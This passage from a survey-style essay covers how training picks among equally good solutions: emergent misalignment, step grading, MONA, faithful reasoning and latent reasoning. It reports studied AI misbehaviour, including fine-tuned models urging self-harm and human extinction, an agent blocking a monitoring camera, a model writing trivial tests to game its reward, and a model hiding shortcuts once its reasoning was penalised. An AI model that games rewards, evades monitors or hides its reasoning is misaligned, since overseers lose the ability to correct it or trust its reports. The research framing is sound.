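With n = 1,000,000 and a λ gap of 10, the right-hand side is 10 × 13.8 / 1,000,000, or about 0.00014. The simple solution is therefore more probable unless its loss per example is higher by at least that much. If the losses are equal, the simple solution is n¹⁰ = 10⁶⁰ times more probable under the formula.

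Even rare examples can produce a gap larger than 0.00014. Suppose a solver that reacts to the word "every" gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01 on problems where the cue misleads it. Its loss on each of those problems is about 4.6. If they make up one problem in 10,000, the average gap is 0.00046, and the sound method is more probable. If they make up one in 100,000, the gap is 0.000046, and the solver that uses the cue is more probable, even though about ten problems in the data contradict it. At this lower rate, the sound method becomes more probable after about 3.3 million examples, because log n / n shrinks as n grows.

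Applying this result to neural networks requires caution. The formula leaves out smaller terms and holds only for large n. More importantly, gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and does not choose weights according to their Bayesian probability, so it could miss a highly probable region. There is also no fixed way to convert the number of examples in the formula into training steps.

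Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the result carries over, mainly on the evidence of an experiment by Carroll and colleagues. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. The networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ and later moved to a memorised solution with a higher one. The theory predicts this order if more training steps work like more data.

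Other networks memorise the training examples first. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. It got at least 99% of the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but its score on held-out problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only at about step 79,000. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Stopping at step 10,000 would have produced a network that solved nearly all the training problems but almost no others.

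A bias towards simplicity helps when the solution you want is a simple one. In Liu and colleagues' bracket example, the flattest solution is also the most useful. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the bias could instead favour the wrong solution. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that satisfies them on most training examples may be much simpler than behaviour that fully respects them. Training could then produce the shortcut even if unlimited data would single out the behaviour the developers want. They present this as a theoretical possibility and do not measure λ for a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one.

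### Two networks that draw the same picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of networks with the same outputs. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws a single picture. Any neuron's activations can be drawn as a picture in the same way, so we can see everything each neuron does.

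One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked, and the program randomly changed the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. Over many rounds, various users bred a picture of a skull without anyone having set it as a target. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that does the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull over 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The two networks' pictures look identical.

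The two networks differ internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it builds the two halves of the skull separately, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

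They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye and left the rest of the skull unchanged. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the whole picture. Pictures of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the Picbreeder apple, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network had the same tidy structure in a less visible form, spread across combinations of neurons. They re-expressed the activations along their main directions of variation and moved the weights in random directions, but the disorder remained. It also appeared in networks built from ReLU units, the standard simple kind, so the unusual mixture of neuron types in Picbreeder networks was not the cause.

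Unlike D'Amour and colleagues' networks, the two skull networks agree on every pixel of the picture, so they can't be compared on new inputs. They differ only when someone changes their weights. This difference is therefore most directly relevant to further training, which also changes weights, and less directly relevant to how a finished model behaves.

The comparison also doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause, because the Picbreeder process also had human selectors, no target, and networks that started small and grew. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that evolved networks towards fixed target pictures without human selection and produced larger, more cumbersome networks. That suggests the lack of a target mattered more than the use of evolution.

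Kumar and colleagues have only indirect evidence about large language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time, as if it used different methods for adding different objects. GPT-4 gets both right, but its answers don't show whether it learned one general method or just enough separate ones. A language model also learns from trillions of tokens, in which the same ideas recur in many forms, while each skull network learned one picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough varied data might unify a fractured representation, but they expect the problem to persist where data are scarce.

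Sheppard and colleagues have since shown that gradient descent can produce more orderly internals. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to rebuild. With this penalty, a network drew nearly the same butterfly using more regular internal patterns. On division modulo 97, the transformer typically needed about a twelfth as many steps to generalise. The task loss therefore allowed a better solution, and the extra training signal helped gradient descent find it. The division result comes from a small transformer on an artificial problem, however.

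### Emergent misalignment as a test case

The most studied case of surprising generalisation in large language models is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task produces bad behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then answered questions unrelated to code by telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for wiping out humanity. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, experts surveyed before the finding was published had not expected anything like it.

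At least two solutions fit such training data. The model could write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or it could become harmful in general. The training examples contain only code, so they do not directly penalise harmful answers to other questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. This looks like a clear case of inductive bias.

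Zhang and colleagues tried to get around that bias by varying the learning schedule, which sets how large the weight changes are at each point in training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports 29 schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better-aligned answers to general questions. With only 24 test questions, they found gaps in alignment of 10 to 19 points on a 100-point scale, but most of that apparent advantage was noise. The gaps shrank as they added questions, and on the largest sets, of 200 and 320 questions, the biggest were between 1.5 and 4.1 points.

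Across these runs, a lower training loss usually went with worse alignment. The loss was therefore a fairly good predictor of how the model would behave elsewhere, which is evidence against the idea that models with equal losses will routinely differ in important ways. But a schedule is only one source of inductive bias. The runs all used the same starting model, dataset and training method, LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have reached the same minimum. There could still be a better-aligned solution with the same loss that none of these schedules reached.

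### The length and method of fine-tuning

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the length of fine-tuning can matter a great deal. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two random seeds. They then gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another model score the completions. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did significantly worse after the insecure code with both seeds.

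Three more were significantly worse with only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 points out of 10 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Chance in training may explain this, but one significant result and one non-significant result do not prove that the seeds truly differ.

The misalignment usually appeared late. Seven combinations of model and seed showed it by the end of training. In five of them, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training early enough to avoid any significant misalignment and keep at least 90% of the coding skill the model would have learned by the end. By step 8 of 40, before the misalignment appeared, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill with one seed and all of it with the other.

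Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment shows that models with nearly the same skill at the training task can behave very differently elsewhere. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' result, because skill and training loss are different measures. A model's loss can keep falling after its test score has levelled off, because the model can keep raising the probability it gives the training answers. Schreiber and Goldstein's early and late models may have had similar skill but quite different losses, so the experiment does not show that models with similar losses can behave very differently.

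How well early stopping works also depends on the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 did worse on the alignment questions, and stopping early never avoided this while keeping 90% of the skill. Reckless medical advice is much closer to general harmfulness than insecure code is, so there may be few solutions in which a model learns to give such advice without becoming more harmful in general.

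The training method can matter too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, on Qwen2.5-32B. Training on insecure code produced broad misalignment under LoRA, but under full fine-tuning only 0.12% of answers to general questions were misaligned. The paper's explanation is that LoRA's small correction has to reuse a general tendency the model already has, while full fine-tuning has room to build something specific to code. However, the result comes from a single seed, and the fully fine-tuned model may have learned less from the training, since it wrote insecure code in only 9.9% of tests.

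### Why the studies disagree about how common it is

Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, trained on different data. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with size. The most affected model had 14 billion parameters, and one with 27 billion hardly changed. They tested nothing above 70 billion, so their result does not rule out a threshold at 200 billion for insecure code, but it does show that the figure of 2 in 12 does not describe emergent misalignment in general.

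Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the test prompts substantially changed how much misalignment it measured. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples initially seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but much of the effect came from a difference in training response length. When the lengths were equal, the models again went back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the training data changed.

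A single misalignment score can also hide differences between models. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each one they computed

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is 0 if fine-tuning changed nothing and 1 if the model now always misbehaves. They then compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same score on the eight questions most studies use. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the shifts differed by more than 0.20. These pairs often differed in their base model or training data, so they are not evidence about equal training losses. But they do suggest a gap in Zhang and colleagues' search, which relied on overall scores for alignment and harmlessness. Two of their runs could have had the same overall score and still have differed in, say, how often they deceived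 people.

### What the starting model contributes

A model already represents many concepts before fine-tuning, and these representations seem to influence how far a new behaviour spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the distance between a test prompt and the training data, measured in the model's activations, strongly predicts how badly the fine-tuned model behaves on that prompt. The study covered only supervised fine-tuning, so the pattern may not hold for reinforcement learning.

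Zhang and colleagues found something similar using activations recorded before fine-tuning. They ran the original model on the test questions, without any answers, and used its activations to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to each question would be. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Unlike the training loss, a model's latent representations can therefore give some warning, before fine-tuning begins, of where the resulting behaviour will spread.

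## Supervising reasoning steps instead of final answers

When several solutions tie on the training loss, inductive bias determines which one the model learns, and it may not be the one developers want. Feedback on written steps can break some of these ties. For example, one solver may react to the word "every" in a question while another works out what the question asks for. A grader can tell them apart if they write different steps.

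### Process-based and outcome-based systems

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this kind of feedback in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Ought was a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Stuhlmüller and Byun place machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers train an outcome-based system end to end on its final results. In a process-based system, people break the task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part directly.

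A system that answers questions by searching the web can be trained on outcomes, on process, or on a mix of the two. The outcome-based version is a network that maps questions to answers, and training can change anything inside it to improve the answers. The process-based version has separate networks for writing search queries, picking out relevant extracts and condensing them into a short answer, and each learns its own job from human demonstrations or feedback. An intermediate version keeps these separate networks but learns whatever search queries lead to highly rated final answers, instead of imitating human queries.

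Dividing a system into parts does not make it process-based. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level. Training adjusts all of MuZero's networks together to win more games, so the network that appears to model how the game unfolds need not represent anything a person would recognise as the game.

### The case for supervising process

Ought's post contains two arguments, and someone could accept either without the other. One concerns tasks whose outcomes nobody can measure in time:

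1. Some important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, choosing policies and doing AI alignment research, yield outcome data too slowly or too expensively to train on.
2. People can divide these tasks into short steps and judge each step without knowing the outcome.
3. A system that does the steps well will do the whole task well.

Nobody can wait thirty years for a training signal, but only some tasks divide into steps that people can judge. Ought's example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards those that are irrelevant or badly biased, and combines the rest. A supervisor can check each of these steps without learning whether the supplements helped. A thirty-year forecast may not divide so neatly. Small errors also add up. If each of a task's 50 steps is right 98% of the time and nobody repairs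 the mistakes, all 50 will be right only 36% of the time.

The other argument concerns gaming:

1. An outcome measure records whether things seem good, which is not quite the same as whether they are good.
2. Strong enough optimisation will find ways to raise the measure without improving what it stands for, such as interfering with a sensor.
3. If the reward for an action does not depend on the action's results, interfering with how people measure those results earns nothing extra.

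Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that talks to the same users many times. If training maximises their total satisfaction, the assistant may steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it.

If this argument holds, supervising reasoning steps reduces the incentive to game the reward but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to judge the steps, and training will favour steps that look good to that judge. Ought also concedes that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system's score on any single measure, and that such training gradually destroys the meaning of the system's parts. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems have already replaced more structured ones.

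### Three practices that share a name

People use "process supervision" for three practices. In task decomposition, designers choose the parts of a system and what each part does. In step grading, a model chooses and writes its own steps, and a person or another model judges each one. In foresight approval, an overseer rewards an action based on how good it looks in advance, without seeing its results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) developed foresight approval into a training method.

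A developer can use any of these practices without the others. The question-answering system that learns its search queries from final ratings uses decomposition without foresight approval. A step grader can see the solution's outcome before grading its steps. An overseer can approve a single large action in advance even if the model wrote no reasoning. Evidence for one practice therefore may not support the others, and most of the experiments concern step grading.

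### Grading a solution whose errors cancel

Suppose John delivers 3 letters to each of 8 houses in the morning and 2 letters to each of 6 houses in the afternoon, then takes back 5 that went to the wrong address. How many letters remain delivered? The answer is 24 + 12 − 5 = 31. A model writes:

3 × 8 = 26

2 × 6 = 10

26 + 10 = 36

36 − 5 = 31

Suppose the first line of a solution is 2 too high and the second is 2 too low, so the errors cancel and the final answer is right. A grader that checks only the final answer gives the solution full marks, but one that checks each step rejects it at the first line.

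A step-level reward model, usually called a process reward model, automates the grading. It gives each step a probability of being correct, and a common way to score the whole solution is to multiply them:

score = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

If the four lines above get 0.10, 0.20, 0.95 and 0.95, the solution scores 0.018. A sound solution with 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.99 scores 0.90. The product can never be higher than its lowest factor, so one step that looks wrong gives the whole solution a low score. The formula also penalizes long solutions, so twenty steps at 0.98 each score only 0.67.

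The errors cancel only because of the particular numbers in this problem. If John had no afternoon round, the same mistake about 3 × 8 would give 26 − 5 = 21 instead of the correct answer, 19. Step grading on a familiar problem can therefore catch a fault that would otherwise show up only on a different problem.

### The first experiments

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome-based and process-based feedback on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. For the most outcome-based method, they sampled solutions from the model and trained it on those that reached the right final answer. For the most process-based method, they trained it on step-by-step solutions written by people. They then sampled 96 solutions per test problem from each trained model and picked one, either by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. Human raters checked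 the steps of solutions whose final answer was right. The reasoning error is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

| Training | How the researchers picked a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
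| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar final-answer error rates but quite different reasoning error rates. Training on final answers also needed much less human-supplied text, at most four tokens per problem compared with hundreds for a full solution. The reasoning error rates are noisy, though. For the model in the top row, the rate is 7.9% if both raters must agree on a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough. For the model in the second row, the rates are 4.8% and 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap. The difference in reasoning errors is more believable because it appears in both comparisons.

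The reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier to learn what a correct step looks like than to work out the answer and compare. When they trained the model in the third row against this kind of reward model, its reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though the reward model had not been trained on step labels. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other domains, a bad step such as manipulating a user may raise the final rating.

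They also tested the models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a different and harder dataset. All the models got between 60% and 70% wrong, and their error rates showed no clear trend by type of supervision. Grading steps had improved reasoning on familiar problems, but there was no sign that it improved answers out of distribution.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, ran a larger comparison at OpenAI on the MATH dataset. They trained reward models based on GPT-4 and tested how well these could pick a correct solution out of many. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions on any reward.

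People labelled each step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but got no closer to the answer, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. In nearly all of the work, they stopped at the first negative step, so in John's problem they would mark 3 × 8 = 26 as negative and leave the other three lines unlabelled. The dataset contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong.

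For each of 500 held-out problems, the step-level reward model chose from up to 1,860 solutions, scoring each by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. The chosen solution had the right final answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The gap grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

That comparison was confounded because the two reward models learned from different solutions, and the outcome-trained one had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, which their large step-level reward model labelled in place of human graders. Step labels produced better results at every amount of data. Step labels also did better on more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, by 72.9% to 63.8%. This is better evidence of generalisation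 than Uesato and colleagues found, but it measures how well the reward model recognises good solutions to new questions, not how well a model trained on step labels would solve them.

A safer method's alignment tax is the performance lost by using it. Lightman and colleagues describe their method's tax as negative, because rewarding human-endorsed reasoning also led to more correct answers. However, they tested the method only on problems with an answer key, and only for choosing among finished solutions. A grader that ranks ordinary attempts well can still do badly when a model is trained to raise the grader's score.

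### What happened after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek tried step-level reward models early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 but abandoned them for several reasons, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The model being trained could also exploit flaws in a learned judge's rewards (reward hacking), and the judge needed its own retraining pipeline to stay up to date. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company also suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

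DeepSeek-R1-Zero instead learned by comparing its own attempts. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and training weighted each one by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 2 of the 16 solutions reach the right answer, those 2 each have an advantage of 2.65 and the other 14 each have −0.38. The advantage applies to the whole text of a solution, so training would reinforce all four lines of a solution like John's, which has two errors that cancel, as strongly as the lines of a sound one.

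If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Step-level rewards can still separate an attempt that went wrong at the end from one that went wrong at the start. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes the related point that a reward model can be accurate and still train a model poorly if it gives the model's attempts nearly equal scores.

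Outcome rewards were enough for strong results in mathematics. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This weakens the claim that step grading is needed for good performance on tasks where a program can check the answers. The result is not evidence about tasks without an answer key, which were the ones Ought had in mind.

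DeepSeek trained the final DeepSeek-R1 partly with rewards that depended on its written reasoning. One reward measured the share of words in the intended language, because the reasoning tended to mix Chinese and English. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. A reward model also checked both the reasoning and the final summary for harmful content.

Some later work on step-level rewards tries to reduce the cost of labels. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, which needs no human labels. A model completes the solution several times from each step (eight in this case), and the step's label is the share of completions that reach the right final answer.

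These labels would be badly wrong in John's problem. After 3 × 8 = 26, correct continuations reach 33, so the label would be close to 0. After the second error, 2 × 6 = 10, correct continuations reach 31, the right answer, so the label would jump to nearly 1. The method would reward the second mistake for cancelling the first. Although these labels are attached to individual steps, they estimate the chance of a right answer, so they are still a form of outcome supervision. Some methods explicitly combine outcome supervision with step grading. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds a discounted reward for the final answer to a separate judgement of each step.

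Other work tries to improve the judge. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains reward models that write out a justification before each verdict, without access to correct answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned judge of steps will be open to gaming, and proposes checking steps with a program instead. Each operation has a declared input type and output type, and the program verifies that the step matches them. Persuasive wording can't influence this check, but if it covers only the form of a step, it will accept 3 × 8 = 26, which takes in two numbers and returns a number. The same paper notes that with agents, models that take actions such as browsing or running code, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct. Recent work therefore estimates this from the eventual outcome, which is again outcome supervision.

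### Approving actions before their results are known

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind address reward hacking that takes several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a, in situation s, that maximises

r(s, a) + expected future rewards.

An early action can therefore earn credit for making later rewards easier to collect, whether or not anyone would approve of how. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, drops the future rewards and maximises

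r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Any long-term planning that training rewards has to be planning that made sense to the overseer.

The simplest experiment in the MONA paper uses a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent (the program choosing the moves) receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended behaviour earns a little under 1. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can then put both boxes in the hole and earn a little under 2. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so training reinforces that move only if it passes the later reward back to it, as ordinary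 reinforcement learning does but MONA does not. Agents with a long enough planning horizon blocked the camera, and the MONA agent did not.

In another experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers scored on those tests. They rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write simple tests that nearly any code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

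Both versions received the same reward for each step. The outcome depended on whether the reward for the code could flow back to the writing of the tests. Step-level rewards alone did not prevent the problem, which is a good reason to distinguish step grading from foresight approval.

The third experiment shows that outcomes can easily re-enter the reward for a step. A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, changing only the nationality made the model's decisions much less accurate, so they depended on nationality even though the rewritten text did not mention it. MONA prevented this dependence, but it returned when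 the foresight reward was replaced with one computed by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision. Math-Shepherd's labels have the same flaw, and Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd among the methods that MONA rules out.

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits in a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. Because Gemini was already good at such programming problems, they had to create room for improvement by telling it in its instructions that it was a bad programmer.

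### Whether foresight is enough for important work

Someone could accept these results and still doubt that a system trained this way would ever do anything important. A model that has spent weeks designing a battery might propose repeating a particular measurement. To an overseer who has not followed the work, hundreds of other proposals would look just as sensible, though perhaps only one would move the project forward. Because training rewards a proposal for how it looks to the overseer, the overseer must be able to pick out the useful one, which could require redoing much of the project.

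Research also involves asking questions to clear up one's own confusions. An overseer can judge whether a question seems worth asking, but can't directly tell whether the model already has the answer. Training would then favour questions that seem useful to the overseer over questions that would help the model.

Foresight approval also discourages good ideas that people don't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players until they worked out how good it was. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA probably wouldn't produce such a move.

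They reply that an overseer only needs to recognise a good action, not think of it, so a model trained on approval can go beyond imitating people. Approval can also draw on far more than a quick look, such as prediction markets or entire research projects, because the overseer can do this work before training rather than while the model is in use. A model could explain its proposal first, which would help with missing context but would also give training more scope to reward persuasive explanations. Finally, developers can choose a planning horizon between one step and the whole project. In the grid experiment, even very noisy approval worked when the horizon was somewhat longer than one step, and the agent still left the camera alone.

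Ought would add that the comparison with outcome-trained systems is unfair where no usable outcomes exist, since an outcome-trained system could not learn the task either. That seems right for thirty-year forecasts but less convincing for the battery, which somebody can eventually build and measure.

The replies imply that the size of the drawback depends on how well overseers can judge, which nobody has measured on a long project. Both language-model experiments had two steps, far too few for missing context to matter. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems because they think better monitoring is enough for those. They see MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

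MONA removes a reason for training to produce long-term scheming, but it does not guarantee that the model has no long-term aims. No improvement in overseers would settle whether it has such aims, because a model that cares only about the next approval and a model with other aims could propose the same steps and earn the same approval. This is the same underspecification problem, except that the models match in approval rather than accuracy.

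### When the written steps are not the whole computation

Step grading has the same problem. It rules out models that write bad steps, but it doesn't rule out any model that writes the approved steps, however the model arrives at them.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasoning is often unfaithful. They arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. Similarly, in the loan experiment, the model described the same finances more favourably for one applicant than for another who differed only in nationality, and never gave nationality as a reason.

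Written reasoning steps can affect a model's answer even when they leave out something else that influenced it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut models off partway through their written steps and made them answer at once. On two sets of logic problems, the models needed between 47% and 98% of their steps before their answers settled. These models were small, but the test shows that their answers depended on the written steps.

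Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning steps can lead it to take shortcuts without mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from the company's full safety report. Over the course of training, open talk of shortcuts in the reasoning, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

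These figures measure different things, but they can be combined in a rough calculation. If the 26% rise holds for the shortcuts themselves, every 100 shortcuts at the start would become 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On this estimate, the penalty changed whether the model mentioned its shortcuts much more than how often it took them.

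In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, such talk stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. However, the analysis covers one small run that nobody designed as an experiment. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Step grading is probably safest where the answer depends on the words being graded and riskiest where the words only report what the model is doing anyway, so the accident does not show that all step grading backfires. When a grader rejects 3 × 8 = 26, the model can't fix the problem just by leaving the line out, because later lines use the number. But if the grader rejects a remark like "I could just special-case the tests", the model can drop the remark and still special-case the tests.

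### Models that reason in vectors

Some newer models do part of their reasoning without writing anything. An ordinary language model turns its final-layer vector into a token, and that token becomes its next input. A latent reasoning model skips the token and feeds the vector h straight back in:

next input = h.

Reasoning in vectors instead of words could be richer and use less compute, because a vector can carry more information than a single word and a few vectors can replace many written tokens. But a grader would have no written steps to read.

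Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, built on language models with 124 million and about a billion parameters. Both learn from written solutions. Coconut, for example, first writes out its reasoning, and training then replaces the written steps with vectors one at a time. Each model used six vectors before answering.

On the logic problems, the models nearly always gave the same answers when forced to answer without the vectors. Earlier work had credited the good results of these designs to a parallel search through many possibilities. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave models the same training for all three ways of answering: directly, with written steps or with vectors. On the logic problems, direct answers scored within half a percentage point of answers that used vectors, so the good results there seem to have come from the training data. On school arithmetic,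 vectors beat direct answers in only two of the four models, by 0.9 and 5.9 points, while written steps beat vectors in all four, by between 3.5 and 29.3 points.

The original Coconut and CODI models did need at least some of their vectors for arithmetic, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often read them. They applied the model's output layer to each vector, as if predicting the next token, and listed the ten most likely tokens. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens for successive vectors included 30, then 40, then 70, the minutes spent on crosswords, on sudokus and in total. The researchers looked for complete correct solutions in the vectors, but did not require numbers given in the question to appear there. They found such solutions for 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right and 24% to 36% of those they got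 wrong. They found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the method rarely finds a solution by chance.

A second method works without a known solution. It starts with a guess about which calculation a vector represents, then changes a number in the question and checks whether the vector changes to match. If crosswords took 11 minutes, the 30 should become 33. Each step was checked three times. For the most readable model, a complete solution was verified for 93% of its correct answers if one successful check per step was enough, and for 67% if all three had to succeed. The larger Coconut model was harder to read, by up to 49 points.

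Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the models use the calculations they found, and they point out that both designs learned from written solutions. A model that learned to reason in vectors during pre-training might reason in ways that don't correspond to any written steps. Their results also cover only one family of designs. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a different technique, recurrent depth, that also lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. A developer who wants to supervise that part of a model's reasoning has to work with its latent representations.

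## The argument for supervising latent representations

Supervising latent representations means using either information about a model's internal states or control over them to help decide how its weights change. For example, a reward based on a probe's reading uses information, while removing the direction that responds to the word "every" during a solver's training uses control, because the solver has to learn without that direction.

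### What counts and what does not

A company that runs a probe on a finished model and gets an alert when the score is high is only monitoring the model, because the weights stay the same. Adding a steering vector during deployment doesn't count as training on latent representations either, because it changes the model's activations but not its weights. Adding the same vector during training does count, because the weights adapt to it. Step grading also changes the weights, but the grader judges text rather than latent representations.

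*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) uses the term "mechanistic supervision" for "the use of data to exert targeted influence over neural network internals". Its method controls which parts of the network each training example can change, without reading anything from the model. This is why the definition above includes control as well as information.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, lists the main ways to use internals in training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026):

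- Add a function of the activations, such as a probe score, to the loss and backpropagate through it. The gradient then shows directly how to change the score.
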